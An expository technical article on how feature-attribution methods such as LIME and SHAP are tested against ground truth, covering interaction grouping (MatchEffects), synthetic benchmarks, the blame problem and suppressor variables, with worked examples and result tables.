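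A failure is most informative when the test's ground truth is the quantity the method is designed to estimate. On a linear model, Kernel SHAP should return w·(x − mean) for each feature, where the mean is taken over its own background data. If it failed to return this, it would be wrong by its own definition, and we would have good reason to expect errors on harder models too.

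## Ground truth when features interact

A linear model has one term per feature, so its formula gives each feature's contribution. Many other models contain interactions, which are terms that depend on several features at once. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) uses 3·x1·x2 as the standard example. This term is zero if either feature is zero, so its value belongs to both features jointly, and the formula does not determine how much each one contributed. A local linear explanation still has to give each feature its own number, but a tester has no correct value to compare each number with.

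In 2023 Carmichael and Scheirer proposed comparing sums instead. If a model has a term for features 2 and 3 together, they add the explanation's numbers for those two features and compare the total with the term's value. An algorithm called MatchEffects selects which numbers to add.

### Matching groups of features

Take the model f = x1 + x2·x3 at the input (1, 2, 3), where the output is 7. MatchEffects proceeds as follows.

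1. Write the model as a sum of effects. An effect is a term that does not split into a sum of smaller terms. Here the effect of {x1} is 1 and the joint effect of {x2, x3} is 6.
2. List the effects in the explanation. LIME and SHAP give one number per feature, so these are {x1}, {x2} and {x3}.
3. Draw a two-sided graph, with the model's effects on the left and the explanation's on the right, and link any two that share a feature. The model's {x1} links to the explanation's {x1}, and {x2, x3} links to both {x2} and {x3}.
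4. Collect everything that is connected, directly or through other effects, into a group. This gives one group for x1 and another for x2 and x3.
5. Add the contributions on each side of each group and compare the totals.

Groups can grow quickly. If the model were x1·x2 + x2·x3, all three features would belong to one group because both terms contain x2. The only remaining check would be whether the explanation's numbers add up to the whole output.

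Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, point out that a model with interactions can be written as a sum of effects in more than one way. For example, x2·x3 equals (x2 − 1)(x3 − 1) + x2 + x3 − 1. At the example input this is 2 + 2 + 3 − 1, so x2 and x3 now have individual effects as well as a joint one. Grouping does solve this problem, because all of these effects fall into the same group and the total is still 6, as long as the constant stays there too.

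### Putting LIME and SHAP on one scale

The comparison needs contributions that add up to the model's output, which neither method returns directly. With binning turned off, LIME fits its regression to standardised features, so its coefficient θ is the change in output per standard deviation σ. Carmichael and Scheirer divide by σ to return to the feature's own units and then multiply by the feature's value:

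LIME contribution = (θ / σ) · x

If x2 has a standard deviation of 0.5 and LIME gives it a coefficient of 1.5, the rescaled coefficient is 3 and the contribution at x2 = 2 is 6.

SHAP values measure the distance from an average, like the centred contributions of a linear model. To undo this, Carmichael and Scheirer add back the average true contribution of the effects in the group, which they estimate from the same background data:

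SHAP total for a group = sum of its SHAP values + average true contribution of its effects

Suppose the background is the single row (0, 1, 1). SHAP then gives the three features 1, 2 and 3. The values for x2 and x3 sum to 5, and adding back the background row's product x2·x3, which is 1, gives the correct converted total of 6. If the background is a row of zeros, SHAP gives 1, 3 and 3, and there is nothing to add back because the product is 0.

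### What the comparison accepts and rejects

The table applies the test to three explanations of the example.

| Explanation | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total for x2 and x3 (truth: 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, zero baseline | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Exact gradient times input | 1 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Lopsided split | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The gradient times the input fails because it counts the product twice. The slope with respect to x2 is the value of x3, so x2 gets 3 × 2 = 6, and likewise x3 gets 2 × 3 = 6. The slopes are exactly right, though. The linear function that has these slopes and equals the model's output at this input is z1 + 3·z2 + 2·z3 − 6, which gives 1 + 6 + 6 − 6 = 7. The intercept of −6 cancels the double counting, but it isn't tied to any feature, so it belongs to no group. A LIME surrogate that found these exact slopes would match the model perfectly at the input and still fail the test.

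The same thing happens without any interaction if a term is curved. The term x² contributes 9 at x = 3, but multiplying its slope there, which is 6, by x gives a contribution of 18.

The lopsided split passes, as SHAP's even one does, and so would a split of −100 and 106. MatchEffects cannot measure how well an explanation divides credit within a group. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, an earlier version of the study, recognise that this could make the test trivial. An explanation that assigned the whole output to one effect containing every feature would get a perfect score. The same problem would arise with most deep neural networks, because all their features interact.

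Their safeguard is a second score, MaIoU, which measures how coarse the matching is. For each link in the graph, it divides the number of features the two effects share by the number that appear in either. These fractions are then averaged within each group and across groups. In the example, the first group scores 1 and the second scores 1/2, so MaIoU is 0.75. A low value indicates that the test has compared large bundles of features, but MaIoU does not measure whether the split inside them is right.

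### Results on synthetic models

For the main experiment, reported in 2023, Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 random formulas from operations such as products, ratios, logarithms and powers. The formulas had between 2 and 1,024 features, of which up to 95% were unused. Each interaction involved two or three features. The inputs were independent and uniform between −1 and 1.

Besides LIME and Kernel SHAP, they tested PDP, MAPLE and SHAPR. PDP averages the model's output over the data while holding one feature fixed. MAPLE uses a forest of decision trees to choose the neighbourhood for a local regression. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that fills in absent features with values that are likely given the known ones.

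In the 2023 results, every method's error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP had the lowest error by both cosine distance, which compares only the direction of two vectors, and Euclidean distance, which also depends on their magnitude. The relative ranking of LIME and MAPLE depended on the measure.

LIME's curve needs careful interpretation because LIME failed to explain most of the models. In 2023, after Carmichael and Scheirer discarded 16 invalid formulas, SHAP succeeded on 91% of the models, PDP on 82%, MAPLE on 80%, SHAPR on 40% and LIME on 39%. MAPLE and SHAPR failed because they ran out of time or memory. LIME typically failed on formulas that accept only a narrow range of values, because it queried them outside that range. This is predictable because LIME samples using normally distributed noise with the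 same standard deviation as the feature. For a feature distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.58, and about 8% of such noise falls outside the range. SHAP mostly avoids this problem because it recombines values from the data.

Among models with many features, LIME explained only the simpler ones, so its average error in 2023 appeared to fall as the number of features rose. The curve therefore makes LIME look more accurate than it is, and the averages for LIME and SHAP come from different sets of models. Comparing the methods only on models that all of them explained would remove this bias but leave out the harder cases.

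### Results on real data

Carmichael and Scheirer also trained models on four real datasets: Boston house prices, COMPAS (reoffending), FICO (home-equity credit) and MNIST (handwritten digits, reduced to 120 pixels). To keep the ground truth known, they used additive models with curved terms and neural networks that process each effect in a separate branch. For MNIST they used a convolutional network whose first layer joins pixels only in pairs. The 2023 cosine distances, where 0 is perfect, 1 means unrelated directions and 2 means opposite ones, were:

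| Dataset | Model | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Additive | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| Boston | Neural network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| COMPAS | Additive | 0.000 | – | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.001 | – | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 |
| FICO | Additive | 0.003 | – | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
| FICO | Neural network | 0.001 | – | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
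| MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

The Boston comparison mostly tests single-feature effects rather than interactions. MaIoU for LIME and SHAP was 0.979 there in 2023, which is what we would expect if eleven of the thirteen features acted alone and the other two had an effect each plus a joint one. LIME's error of 0.709 on the Boston additive model must therefore come mainly from single-feature terms. MaIoU was 0.971 on COMPAS, 0.659 on FICO and 0.5 on MNIST, where every effect involves two pixels.

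Constants are one likely cause. A fitted additive model can add 10 to one term and subtract 10 from another without changing any prediction. If we rewrite the example as (x1 + 10) + (x2·x3 − 10), the true effects become 11 and −4. An explanation of 1 and 6, which was perfect before, now has a cosine distance of 1.18. SHAP is unaffected because its conversion adds back the new averages, which are 10 and −10 with a zero baseline. LIME's conversion has no such step. Carmichael and Scheirer observed in 2023 that some explanations followed the true shape of a feature's effect but were too high or too low, as we would expect if constants were the cause.

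#### Predicting well and attributing well

The contributions in an explanation add up to an estimate of the model's output. In 2023, Carmichael and Scheirer used this to check whether the methods that predicted the output best also attributed it best. The rank correlation between prediction accuracy and attribution accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 across datasets and models. They concluded that an explanation method can predict accurately without being faithful, and vice versa.

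The correlations are weak evidence for this. On COMPAS and FICO they cover only four methods, and two random rankings of four methods agree perfectly one time in 24. The 2023 paper also describes the statistic once with cosine distance and once with cosine similarity, and switching between them would reverse its sign. The worked example is better evidence, because its surrogate predicts the output exactly but the surrogate's contributions for x2 and x3 add up to double the true effect.

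*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns each method's explanations into a predictor and scores the method only by how much of the variation in a black-box model's output the predictor reproduces. SHAP did best at 82%, and LIME reached 76%. This difference is much smaller than the one on Carmichael and Scheirer's additive models. The contrast is only suggestive because the studies used different models and data, but it is what we would expect if prediction and attribution are separate skills.

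### Why exact SHAP cannot fail

SHAP's near-perfect scores follow largely from how the test defines the truth. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, list the properties responsible. The Shapley values of a sum of functions are the sums of each function's Shapley values, so we can treat each effect separately. A feature that an effect does not use gets nothing from it. The features it does use get shares that add up to the effect's value minus its average over the background. Within each group, the SHAP values therefore add up to the true total minus its average, and the conversion restores the average. Exact SHAP would thus score zero error on every model in the experiment, whatever its interactions. For models without interactions, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) proved the stronger result that SHAP recovers each feature's own term, even if the features are correlated.

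The conversion also improves the scores of inexact SHAP values. If SHAP returned zero for every feature, the test would replace those zeros with the model's average true contributions and score the averages. In the earlier linear example, f = 2·x1 − x2 + 3·x3, the averages are 0, 0 and 2.7, and the true contributions are 1, −2.5 and 3. The cosine distance between them is 0.26, so an explanation with no information would get a fairly good score.

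The experiment does test how well the software estimates Shapley values. Sampling adds little error to Kernel SHAP's estimates when features do not interact, but Mayer and Wüthrich show that when they do, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of sampled sets. Pairing each sampled set with its complement makes the estimate exact, but only if no interaction involves more than two features. This fits the tiny errors on Boston and COMPAS and the larger ones on synthetic models with many features and three-way interactions. The MNIST result is harder to explain. With 120 pixels, Kernel SHAP samples only a small fraction of the possible sets, but no interaction involves more than two pixels, so a version that pairs each set with its complement should make no sampling error.

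Carmichael and Scheirer reported in 2023 that SHAP failed to explain an interaction in the formula x1 + exp(x4) + log(x1·x4) + x4/x1, but the cause is more likely to be numerical or a fault in the experiment than SHAP's way of dividing credit. They found that SHAP's total moved further from the truth as one feature approached zero, with an average cosine distance of 0.492. All four terms belong to one group, and Kernel SHAP forces its values to add up to the output minus the background average, so the way it divides credit within the group should not affect the total. A wrong background average would shift every explanation by the same amount, so it could not produce a growing gap either.

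SHAPR's errors have a different source on real data. It shares credit among correlated features, so its attributions should differ from a ground truth taken from the formula when house characteristics or neighbouring pixels are correlated. The synthetic models had independent features, so both versions of SHAP estimate the same values there, and SHAPR's worse results in 2023 must come from estimation error.

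The additive truth is still a reasonable standard. Its effects are the amounts that the model adds to produce its output, and many users read LIME's numbers as such amounts. A high error is good evidence against that reading, but weaker evidence that LIME's estimates of the model's slopes are wrong, because the error also reflects curved terms and constants. A fairer comparison would subtract averages from the truth and use w·(x − mean) as LIME's attribution, as SHAP's definition already does.

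### Tests that judge the division of credit

Some newer benchmarks score each feature separately, which requires a rule for dividing joint effects. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built small neural networks by hand so that they knew exactly how each one worked. In one network, a categorical feature c switches the weight of a continuous feature x. The mean squared errors, averaged over five trials, were:

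| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.073 |
| LIME | 0.090 to 0.099 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.128 |

Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input. Gradient times input counts a product twice under MatchEffects, but it is now perfect, and Kernel SHAP is worse than LIME.

Much of this reversal comes from how the ground truth is defined. Suppose the weight of x is 1 when c = 0 and 3 when c = 1. For the input x = 2, c = 1, the output is 6. Lee and colleagues define the ground truth by setting x to zero first and then c. Removing x lowers the output from 6 to 0, and then removing c changes nothing, so x gets 6 and c gets 0. If they removed c first, the output would fall from 6 to 2 and then to 0, so c would get 4 and x would get 2. The Shapley value averages the two orders and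 gives x 4 and c 2. The benchmark counts this as an error, although all three answers would pass MatchEffects. In another of their networks, where a categorical feature cancels a continuous one, Lee and colleagues remove the categorical feature first.

Shapley value sampling and Kernel SHAP estimate the same quantity, so the difference between their scores probably reflects estimation error. Exact Shapley values would still have some error, which comes from the benchmark's rule. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results of LIME and Kernel SHAP to the use of linear surrogates for nonlinear models. Shapley value sampling fits no surrogate, so this cannot explain its error.

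Another approach is to give each interaction its own number instead of dividing it among the features. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, tested such methods on functions with known interactions, including x1 + x2 + 5·x3·x4. When applied directly to the true functions, an extension of Shapley values called k-SII ranked the interacting pairs first every time. On random forests, boosted trees and neural networks trained on data from these functions, about 94% to 95% of its top-ranked pairs were correct. Some of the remaining errors may come from the models, which may not have learned the functions' interactions exactly.

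A correct interaction value can still leave a feature's role unclear. Oh compares two rules for features that are each equally likely to be high or low. Under the first rule, the output is 1 if either x1 or x2 is high, and in the input being explained both are high. Under the second, the output is 1 only if both are high, and in the input x1 is high but x2 is low. The interaction value is −0.25 in both cases, and the Shapley formula gives x1 the same share, 0.125. Yet x1 is redundant in the first case because x2 would have been enough, while in the second it has no effect because the low x2 already makes the output 0.

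This problem is fairly common in practice. Oh labelled features in real data by how they acted, for example as "redundant" or "gated" (blocked by another feature). Among pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values, 45% to 57% received different labels. In tests with known answers, the sign and size of the interaction values never separated redundant features from gated ones. Oh's method also measures what the remaining features achieve without the feature in question, and it identified about three-quarters of each kind. The same rule worked about as well when Oh applied it to k-SII values, so Shapley-based methods can provide the missing information, but they need more than one number per feature to do so.

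## Ground truth planted in synthetic data

Researchers can also write the rule that labels the training data, train a model on that data, and score explanations of the model against the rule. If the rule is "approve the loan when 2 × income − debt exceeds 5", they know that income and debt matter and that age does not. The model can be of any type, including a deep network with no readable formula. But the test assumes that the model works the way the rule does.

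### Guidotti's generator

Guidotti's *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (2021) introduced a generator that writes the rule at random. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, outlines how it produces truths for linear explanations, and teex, a Python library for testing explanations, contains a working version:

1. Write a random formula. Each feature adds one term, which is either a function of that feature alone, such as its square or sine, or a combination with another feature, such as their product.
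2. Draw inputs with independent, normally distributed features. Label an input 1 if the formula gives a value above zero and 0 otherwise. The decision boundary is where the formula equals zero.
3. To explain an input x, find the nearest generated input with the other label, then the input closest to that one with x's own label. This second input lies near the boundary.
4. Take the derivative of the formula with respect to each feature at that point. These derivatives are the planted importances.

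Suppose the formula is x1² − x2 and the input is (3, 0). The formula gives 9, so the label is 1. The nearest point on the boundary is (1, 1), where the derivatives are 2 and −1. At the input, the derivatives are 6 and −1, and the two terms contribute 9 and 0. Measuring a classifier at the boundary is reasonable, because small changes at (3, 0) would not alter the label. But neither LIME nor SHAP is designed to estimate a derivative at some other point, so both can score poorly because they estimate something else.

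The teex version also rescales the derivatives. For each feature, the lowest derivative among the explained inputs becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1. In the sample output of teex's *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations*, the ground truth for the first input is (1, 1, 0.19, −0.30) when the library explains 100 inputs together, (1, 1, 1, −1) when it explains ten, and (1, 1, 1, 1) when it explains that input alone. The ground truth for one prediction should not depend on which other inputs the tester includes. Rescaling can also reverse a sign. For example, a feature whose derivatives run from 0.1 to 0.5 gets −1 at the low end, even though increasing that feature always raises the formula's value. Testers should use the derivatives from before rescaling.

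### Explaining the rule or a trained model

According to teex's documentation, Guidotti devised the method to generate transparent classifiers rather than data. A tester can give one of these classifiers to LIME or SHAP as if it were a black-box model. Because the classifier isn't trained, learning errors cannot affect the result.

Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Go Linear*, used the generator in this way to test their own method, ILLUME. Their correctness scores, where higher is better, were:

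| Number of features | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.420 | 0.267 | 0.102 | 0.076 | 0.054 |
| SHAP | 0.303 | 0.350 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| One logistic regression for all inputs | 0.275 | 0.217 | 0.107 | 0.092 | 0.080 |
| ILLUME | 0.588 | 0.476 | 0.181 | 0.133 | 0.077 |

With 16 or more features, LIME did slightly worse than a single logistic regression, which gives every input the same coefficients. Errors in a trained model can't explain these scores, but the definition of truth could, as well as the methods, because the truth is a set of slopes near the boundary and SHAP returns contributions.

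The alternative is to train a model on the generated data and explain that model. Akhavan Rahnama did this in 2023 with a logistic regression and 1,000 noisy inputs generated from the rule 2·x0 − x1. The planted truth was the same for every input, regardless of what the regression had learned. This approach lets researchers test explanations of realistic black-box models, but any difference between the model and the rule counts as an error in the explanation.

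### The standard test sets

Four rules appear in many studies. They come from the 2018 paper that introduced L2X, a method that selects the most informative features. Each dataset has ten features, most of them irrelevant except in the switch dataset, and draws its labels at random with these log-odds:

| Test set | Log-odds of label 1 |
|---|---|
| XOR | x1·x2 |
| Orange skin | x1² + x2² + x3² + x4² − 4 |
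| Nonlinear additive | −100·sin(2·x1) + 2·abs(x2) + x3 + exp(−x4) |
| Switch | the orange skin rule on x2 to x5, or the nonlinear additive rule on x6 to x9, depending on x1 |

In the switch dataset, x1 comes from one of two normal distributions, centred at 3 and −3, and that choice determines which rule applies. Akhavan Rahnama objects that the first three datasets have the same ground truth for every input, so they do not test whether an explanation is right about a particular input.

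A test that expects the relevant features to rank highest can penalise a correct explanation. In the orange skin data, x1² averages 1, so an input with x1 = 1 gets the average contribution from that feature. The exact SHAP value of x1 for the log-odds is therefore zero, the same as for an irrelevant feature. The test counts this as a mistake because it expects x1 among the top four features.

*A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (Moustafa, 2025) deals with the objection by storing a separate ground truth for each input. Its generator divides the inputs into groups, labels each group using one of up to twelve rules, and records which rule and features produced each label.

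### XAI-Bench

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, released a library called XAI-Bench that uses synthetic data differently. What it plants is the distribution of the features. Many tests need to know which values an absent feature is likely to take, given the features that are present. With real data, testers can only estimate this, but with normally distributed features they can calculate it. If the absent features have mean μ1 and the known ones have mean μ2 and values x2, the absent features are normal with

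mean = μ1 + Σ12·Σ22⁻¹·(x2 − μ2)

covariance = Σ11 − Σ12·Σ22⁻¹·Σ21

where the Σ terms are blocks of the covariance matrix. For two standardised features with correlation 0.8, a known value of 2 gives the other feature a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.36.

The library offers four kinds of target. The linear target gives the features weights of 0, 1, 2 and so on. The piecewise linear target uses these weights when the features add up to a positive number and reverses their order otherwise. The piecewise constant target adds up step functions, and the nonlinear additive target adds up curves such as cosines and absolute values. Liu and colleagues score explanations with five metrics:

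- Faithfulness replaces one feature at a time with its likely values and correlates the changes in output with the explanation's numbers.
- Monotonicity adds features in the order the explanation ranks them and checks whether the changes in output follow that order.
- ROAR (remove and retrain) removes the highest-ranked features from the data and trains the model again.
- GT-Shapley correlates the explanation's numbers with exact Shapley values.
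- Infidelity adds noise to the input and measures how badly the explanation predicts the change in output.

All of these metrics except ROAR query the trained model and do not compare the explanation with the planted rule. If a network has learned something else, the exact Shapley values still describe the network.

The metrics depend on how the tester fills in absent features. Suppose a model's output is x1, and a second feature, x2, has a correlation of 0.8 with x1. When both features equal 1, knowing x2 alone raises the expected output to 0.8. The exact Shapley values are therefore 0.6 for x1 and 0.4 for x2, although the model never uses x2. Standard SHAP instead gives 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Liu and colleagues also provide a version that fills in absent features independently, and recommend it when the explanation should be true to the model.

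#### Results from 2021

In one 2021 experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a neural network on the nonlinear additive target, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of features:

| Metric | Random numbers | LIME | SHAP | SHAPR | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.002 | 0.524 | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.478 |
| Monotonicity | 0.525 | 0.517 | 0.537 | 0.550 | 0.543 |
| ROAR | 0.380 | 0.432 | 0.455 | 0.465 | 0.432 |
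| GT-Shapley | 0.004 | 0.711 | 0.810 | 0.930 | 0.530 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.114 | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.019 |

SHAPR scores higher than SHAP on GT-Shapley, as expected, because SHAPR and the metric fill in absent features the same way. Monotonicity scores differ little between real explanations and random numbers. The breakDown method had the best monotonicity score in 2021, at 0.562, but the worst GT-Shapley score, at −0.127.

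Faithfulness scores generally fell as the correlation between features rose. In the 2021 results for the linear target, most methods scored above 0.9 when the features were independent, but LIME's score dropped by as much as 90% at a correlation of 0.99. This may be partly because the reference importances also change with correlation. For a linear model, replacing a feature changes the output by the feature's weight times the difference between its value and the value predicted from the other features. When the features are independent, the predicted value is the feature's average, so the reference importance is the centred contribution. At a correlation of 0.99, a feature may be far from its average but very close to its predicted value, so its reference importance is almost zero. Because the reference importances change even when the model's weights stay the same, a lower score does not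 prove that LIME became less faithful to the model.

Liu and colleagues also built synthetic copies of two real datasets. For wine quality, they generated features with the same covariances as the real ones and labelled them with a nearest-neighbour model fitted to the real wines. This partly answers Akhavan Rahnama's complaint that synthetic data lack the complexity of real data. In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models* (2025), Islam, Weber and colleagues similarly made a synthetic copy of flight-delay data, which also protects the original records.

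#### XAI-Bench in 2026

Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, used XAI-Bench to test networks that supply their own explanations. For each input, a network called an IMN produces one weight per feature and an intercept, and its prediction is the weighted sum. Nothing forces these weights to match the network's slopes, so Hammer and colleagues added a penalty for weights that predict the outputs of nearby inputs badly. They call the result LFR-IMN. LIME and SHAP explained a separate network without such weights. The average results over ten runs were:

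| Target | Metric | Random | LIME | SHAP | IMN | LFR-IMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Shapley correlation | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Linear | Scaled infidelity | 5.98 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Nonlinear | Shapley correlation | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Nonlinear | Scaled infidelity | 6.00 | 0.43 | 1.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Piecewise | Shapley correlation | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
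| Piecewise | Scaled infidelity | 8.81 | 3.20 | 4.38 | 3.95 | 0.13 |

Scaled infidelity treats the explanation's numbers as slopes and measures their squared error, so lower is better. The metric favours LFR-IMN, because its training penalises almost the same error. The metric is also a poor test of SHAP, which doesn't estimate slopes. The results show that the penalty works, but they are weaker evidence that LIME and SHAP misdescribe the network they explain.

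The Shapley correlations are harder to interpret. LIME scored at least as well as SHAP on all three targets, even though only SHAP estimates Shapley values. On the nonlinear target both scored close to random, but in 2021 they scored 0.711 and 0.810 on the same type of target with a different network. A score from XAI-Bench is therefore weak evidence of how the same method will do with another network or other settings.

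### The blame problem

When an explanation doesn't match a planted rule, the explanation may be wrong about the model, or it may correctly describe a model that learned something else. Akhavan Rahnama, who also led the work on MIAS, calls this the blame problem. He argues that the only tests that avoid this problem are those that take the ground truth from a transparent model's formula.

Two nearly identical features are enough to cause the problem. Suppose two thermometers measure the same temperature. The first reading, x1, follows a standard normal distribution, and the second, x2, equals x1 plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The rule assigns label 1 when x1 is above zero, but the trained model predicts 1 when x2 is above zero. The model is right for 96.8% of inputs. A faithful explanation puts all the weight on x2 and gets the worst possible score against the rule, while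 an explanation that puts all the weight on x1 gets a perfect score even though the model doesn't use x1.

Training does little to make a model use the input in the rule rather than a near-copy of it. If the target is 2·x1 and x2 nearly equals x1, weights of 1 and 1 predict almost as well as weights of 2 and 0. A penalty on squared weights even favours the equal split, because the squares add up to 2 rather than 4.

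*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, recommends synthetic datasets that allow only one valid rationale. Independent features help but are not always sufficient. Akhavan Rahnama points to OpenXAI's synthetic data, where the planted truth for one cluster omits a feature that the trained network uses to separate that cluster from its neighbours.

### Does a well-fitted model solve the problem?

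One reply is that a model that predicts well must have learned something close to the rule, so the remaining disagreement comes mostly from the explanation. This argument can be convincing, as in a test by Hammer and colleagues, who generated data from the rule 1 + x1 + x2 + x1·x2 plus noise, with independent features. Even a perfect model would have a mean squared error of 0.0100, and their IMN reached 0.0115. Because the IMN had learned the rule almost exactly, the error lies in its weights, which were −0.005 and 0.009 for an input where the true slopes were 0.667 and 0.905.

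A better fit does not solve the problem in the thermometer example. If the error in the second reading has a standard deviation of 0.01, the model is right for 99.7% of inputs but still relies entirely on the wrong reading. To detect this, the tester would have to use inputs where x1 and x2 are independent, on which the model's accuracy would fall to 50%.

The standard test sets have a similar weakness. In the nonlinear additive rule, the sine term ranges from −100 to 100, while the other three terms usually add up to less than 10. A model that used only x1 would predict the same class as the full rule for about 99% of inputs, yet the planted truth lists four features. In XOR, the labels are so noisy that a perfect copy of the rule would predict only about 63% of them correctly, so low accuracy doesn't show that a model has failed to learn the rule.

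#### Noise that the model memorises

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, planted three rules in data with 20 features, of which only five or six mattered, and trained a neural network on each dataset. The results for LIME and for a version of SHAP designed for neural networks were:

| Rule | Rank correlation, LIME | Rank correlation, SHAP | Share given to irrelevant features, LIME | Share given to irrelevant features, SHAP |
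|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.696 | 0.642 | 17% | 16% |
| Sparse nonlinear | 0.358 | 0.511 | 62% | 41% |
| Interaction | 0.230 | 0.466 | 63% | 50% |

The linear scores are better than they look. Fifteen features tie at zero in the ground truth, so an explanation that gives every feature a different number cannot score above 0.76.

The large shares given to irrelevant features may not all be errors. Katakam added noise to the scores that decide the labels, so some training labels contradict the rule, yet the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data. To fit those labels, they must have learned something besides the rule, and they could have used the irrelevant features to do it. On test data, accuracy for the interaction rule was 84%, and Katakam attributes the whole shortfall to noise. A rough calculation from the published formula suggests that the noise changes only about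 one label in ten, so a network that learned the rule exactly would reach about 90%.

Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, gave irrelevant features the smallest share on all three datasets. It filters out directions in which the network's output varies little across the training data. The same filter could hide an irrelevant feature that the network does use for a particular input, so an explanation might match the rule better because it is less faithful to the network.

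#### Keeping only correct predictions

Katakam scores only inputs that the network classifies correctly, because the network may use other features when it gets the answer wrong. *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods* (Amiri, Weber and colleagues, 2020) does the same. But the network can also use other features to reach a correct answer, as the thermometers show.

Amiri and colleagues' loan dataset, which contained only 54 inputs, shows another limit. Their networks classified all 54 correctly but could still differ from the rule on the artificial inputs that LIME uses to query them.

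Poor fit can also distort a benchmark's overall score. Moustafa trained a model on each of 4,082 datasets and chose eleven that ranged from the easiest to the hardest to predict. His fidelity score gives more weight to the more complex datasets. If the models fit those datasets worst, the score depends most on the datasets where the planted truth is least likely to describe the model.

### Suppressor variables

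Even if a model learns the best possible rule, researchers can disagree about which features an explanation should name. Suppose a warehouse wants to predict the net weight of goods in a crate from the gross weight and the weight of the empty crate. Net weight and crate weight are independent and vary by the same amount. Gross weight alone explains half the variation in net weight. With both features the prediction is exact:

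net weight = gross weight − crate weight

Crate weight on its own carries no information about net weight. It is useful only because it removes an unwanted part of the gross weight. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

If the gross weight is 3 kg above average and the crate is 2 kg above average, the model predicts a net weight 1 kg above average. Standard SHAP gives gross weight a value of 3 and crate weight a value of −2. The version of SHAP that fills in absent features with likely values is truer to the data, but it still gives a nonzero value to the suppressor, crate weight, which has no association with the target. Knowing only the gross weight raises the expected net weight by 1.5 kg, and then learning the crate weight lowers it by 0.5 kg. Learning the crate weight first does not change the expected net weight. Averaged over the two orders, crate weight gets −0.25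 and gross weight gets 1.25.

Haufe and colleagues raised the issue in 2014 for linear models of brain-imaging data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), by Wilming, Haufe and colleagues, defines a feature as important only if it is statistically dependent on the target. They planted suppressors in linear data and found that many popular explanation methods performed poorly by this standard. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds practical reasons for the definition. A domain expert would not expect a suppressor among the important features, and changing it in the real world would not change the target, just as using a heavier crate would not change the weight of the goods inside.

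*EXACT* (2024) presents a benchmark platform built on this definition. It argues that nobody can understand a model with several features without knowing the distribution of its training data. The weight of −1 on the crate supports this, since it makes sense only to someone who knows that gross weight includes the crate.

Akhavan Rahnama disagrees and argues that explanations must describe the model rather than the process that generated the data. If someone enters a crate weight 1 kg higher and leaves the gross weight unchanged, the model's prediction falls by 1 kg, so an explanation that left out the crate weight would misrepresent the model. Similarly, a lender that must report the factors it actually scored cannot omit one because that factor alone does not predict default.

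*Explainable AI needs formalization* warns that a high attribution score for a protected attribute, such as sex, need not mean that the model "uses" it for prediction, because the model may only be removing its influence from other features. That is a good reason to be careful about why the attribute is there, but the output still depends on it, so a faithful explanation should name it. A scientist looking for causes of a disease has a better case for excluding such suppressors. The planted truth should then come from the data, and a low score against it shows that the explanation does not suit the scientist's purpose, even if it is faithful to the model.

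### Imitating the model and predicting the target

A linear surrogate can also be true to a model without being a good description of the data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, compared three models of medical insurance costs: a neural network, a linear regression trained on the real costs, and a linear surrogate trained to imitate the network. The surrogate covers all inputs rather than the neighbourhood of one. The scores are R², the share of variation that a model explains:

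| Comparison | R² |
|---|---|
| Network against real costs | 0.87 |
| Linear regression against real costs | 0.78 |
| Surrogate against the network | 0.92 |
| Surrogate against real costs | 0.67 |

The surrogate imitated the network well but predicted costs worse than the plain regression. Eshbaugh concludes that the surrogate missed the parts of the network that made the network more accurate. This explains why the surrogate did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than the regression, which is also linear and misses the same curves and interactions. With least squares and enough data, a surrogate can predict worse than the regression only by copying the network's linear errors, such as predictions that are consistently too high. An explanation of the network should reproduce those errors, even though they make it a less accurate description of insurance costs.

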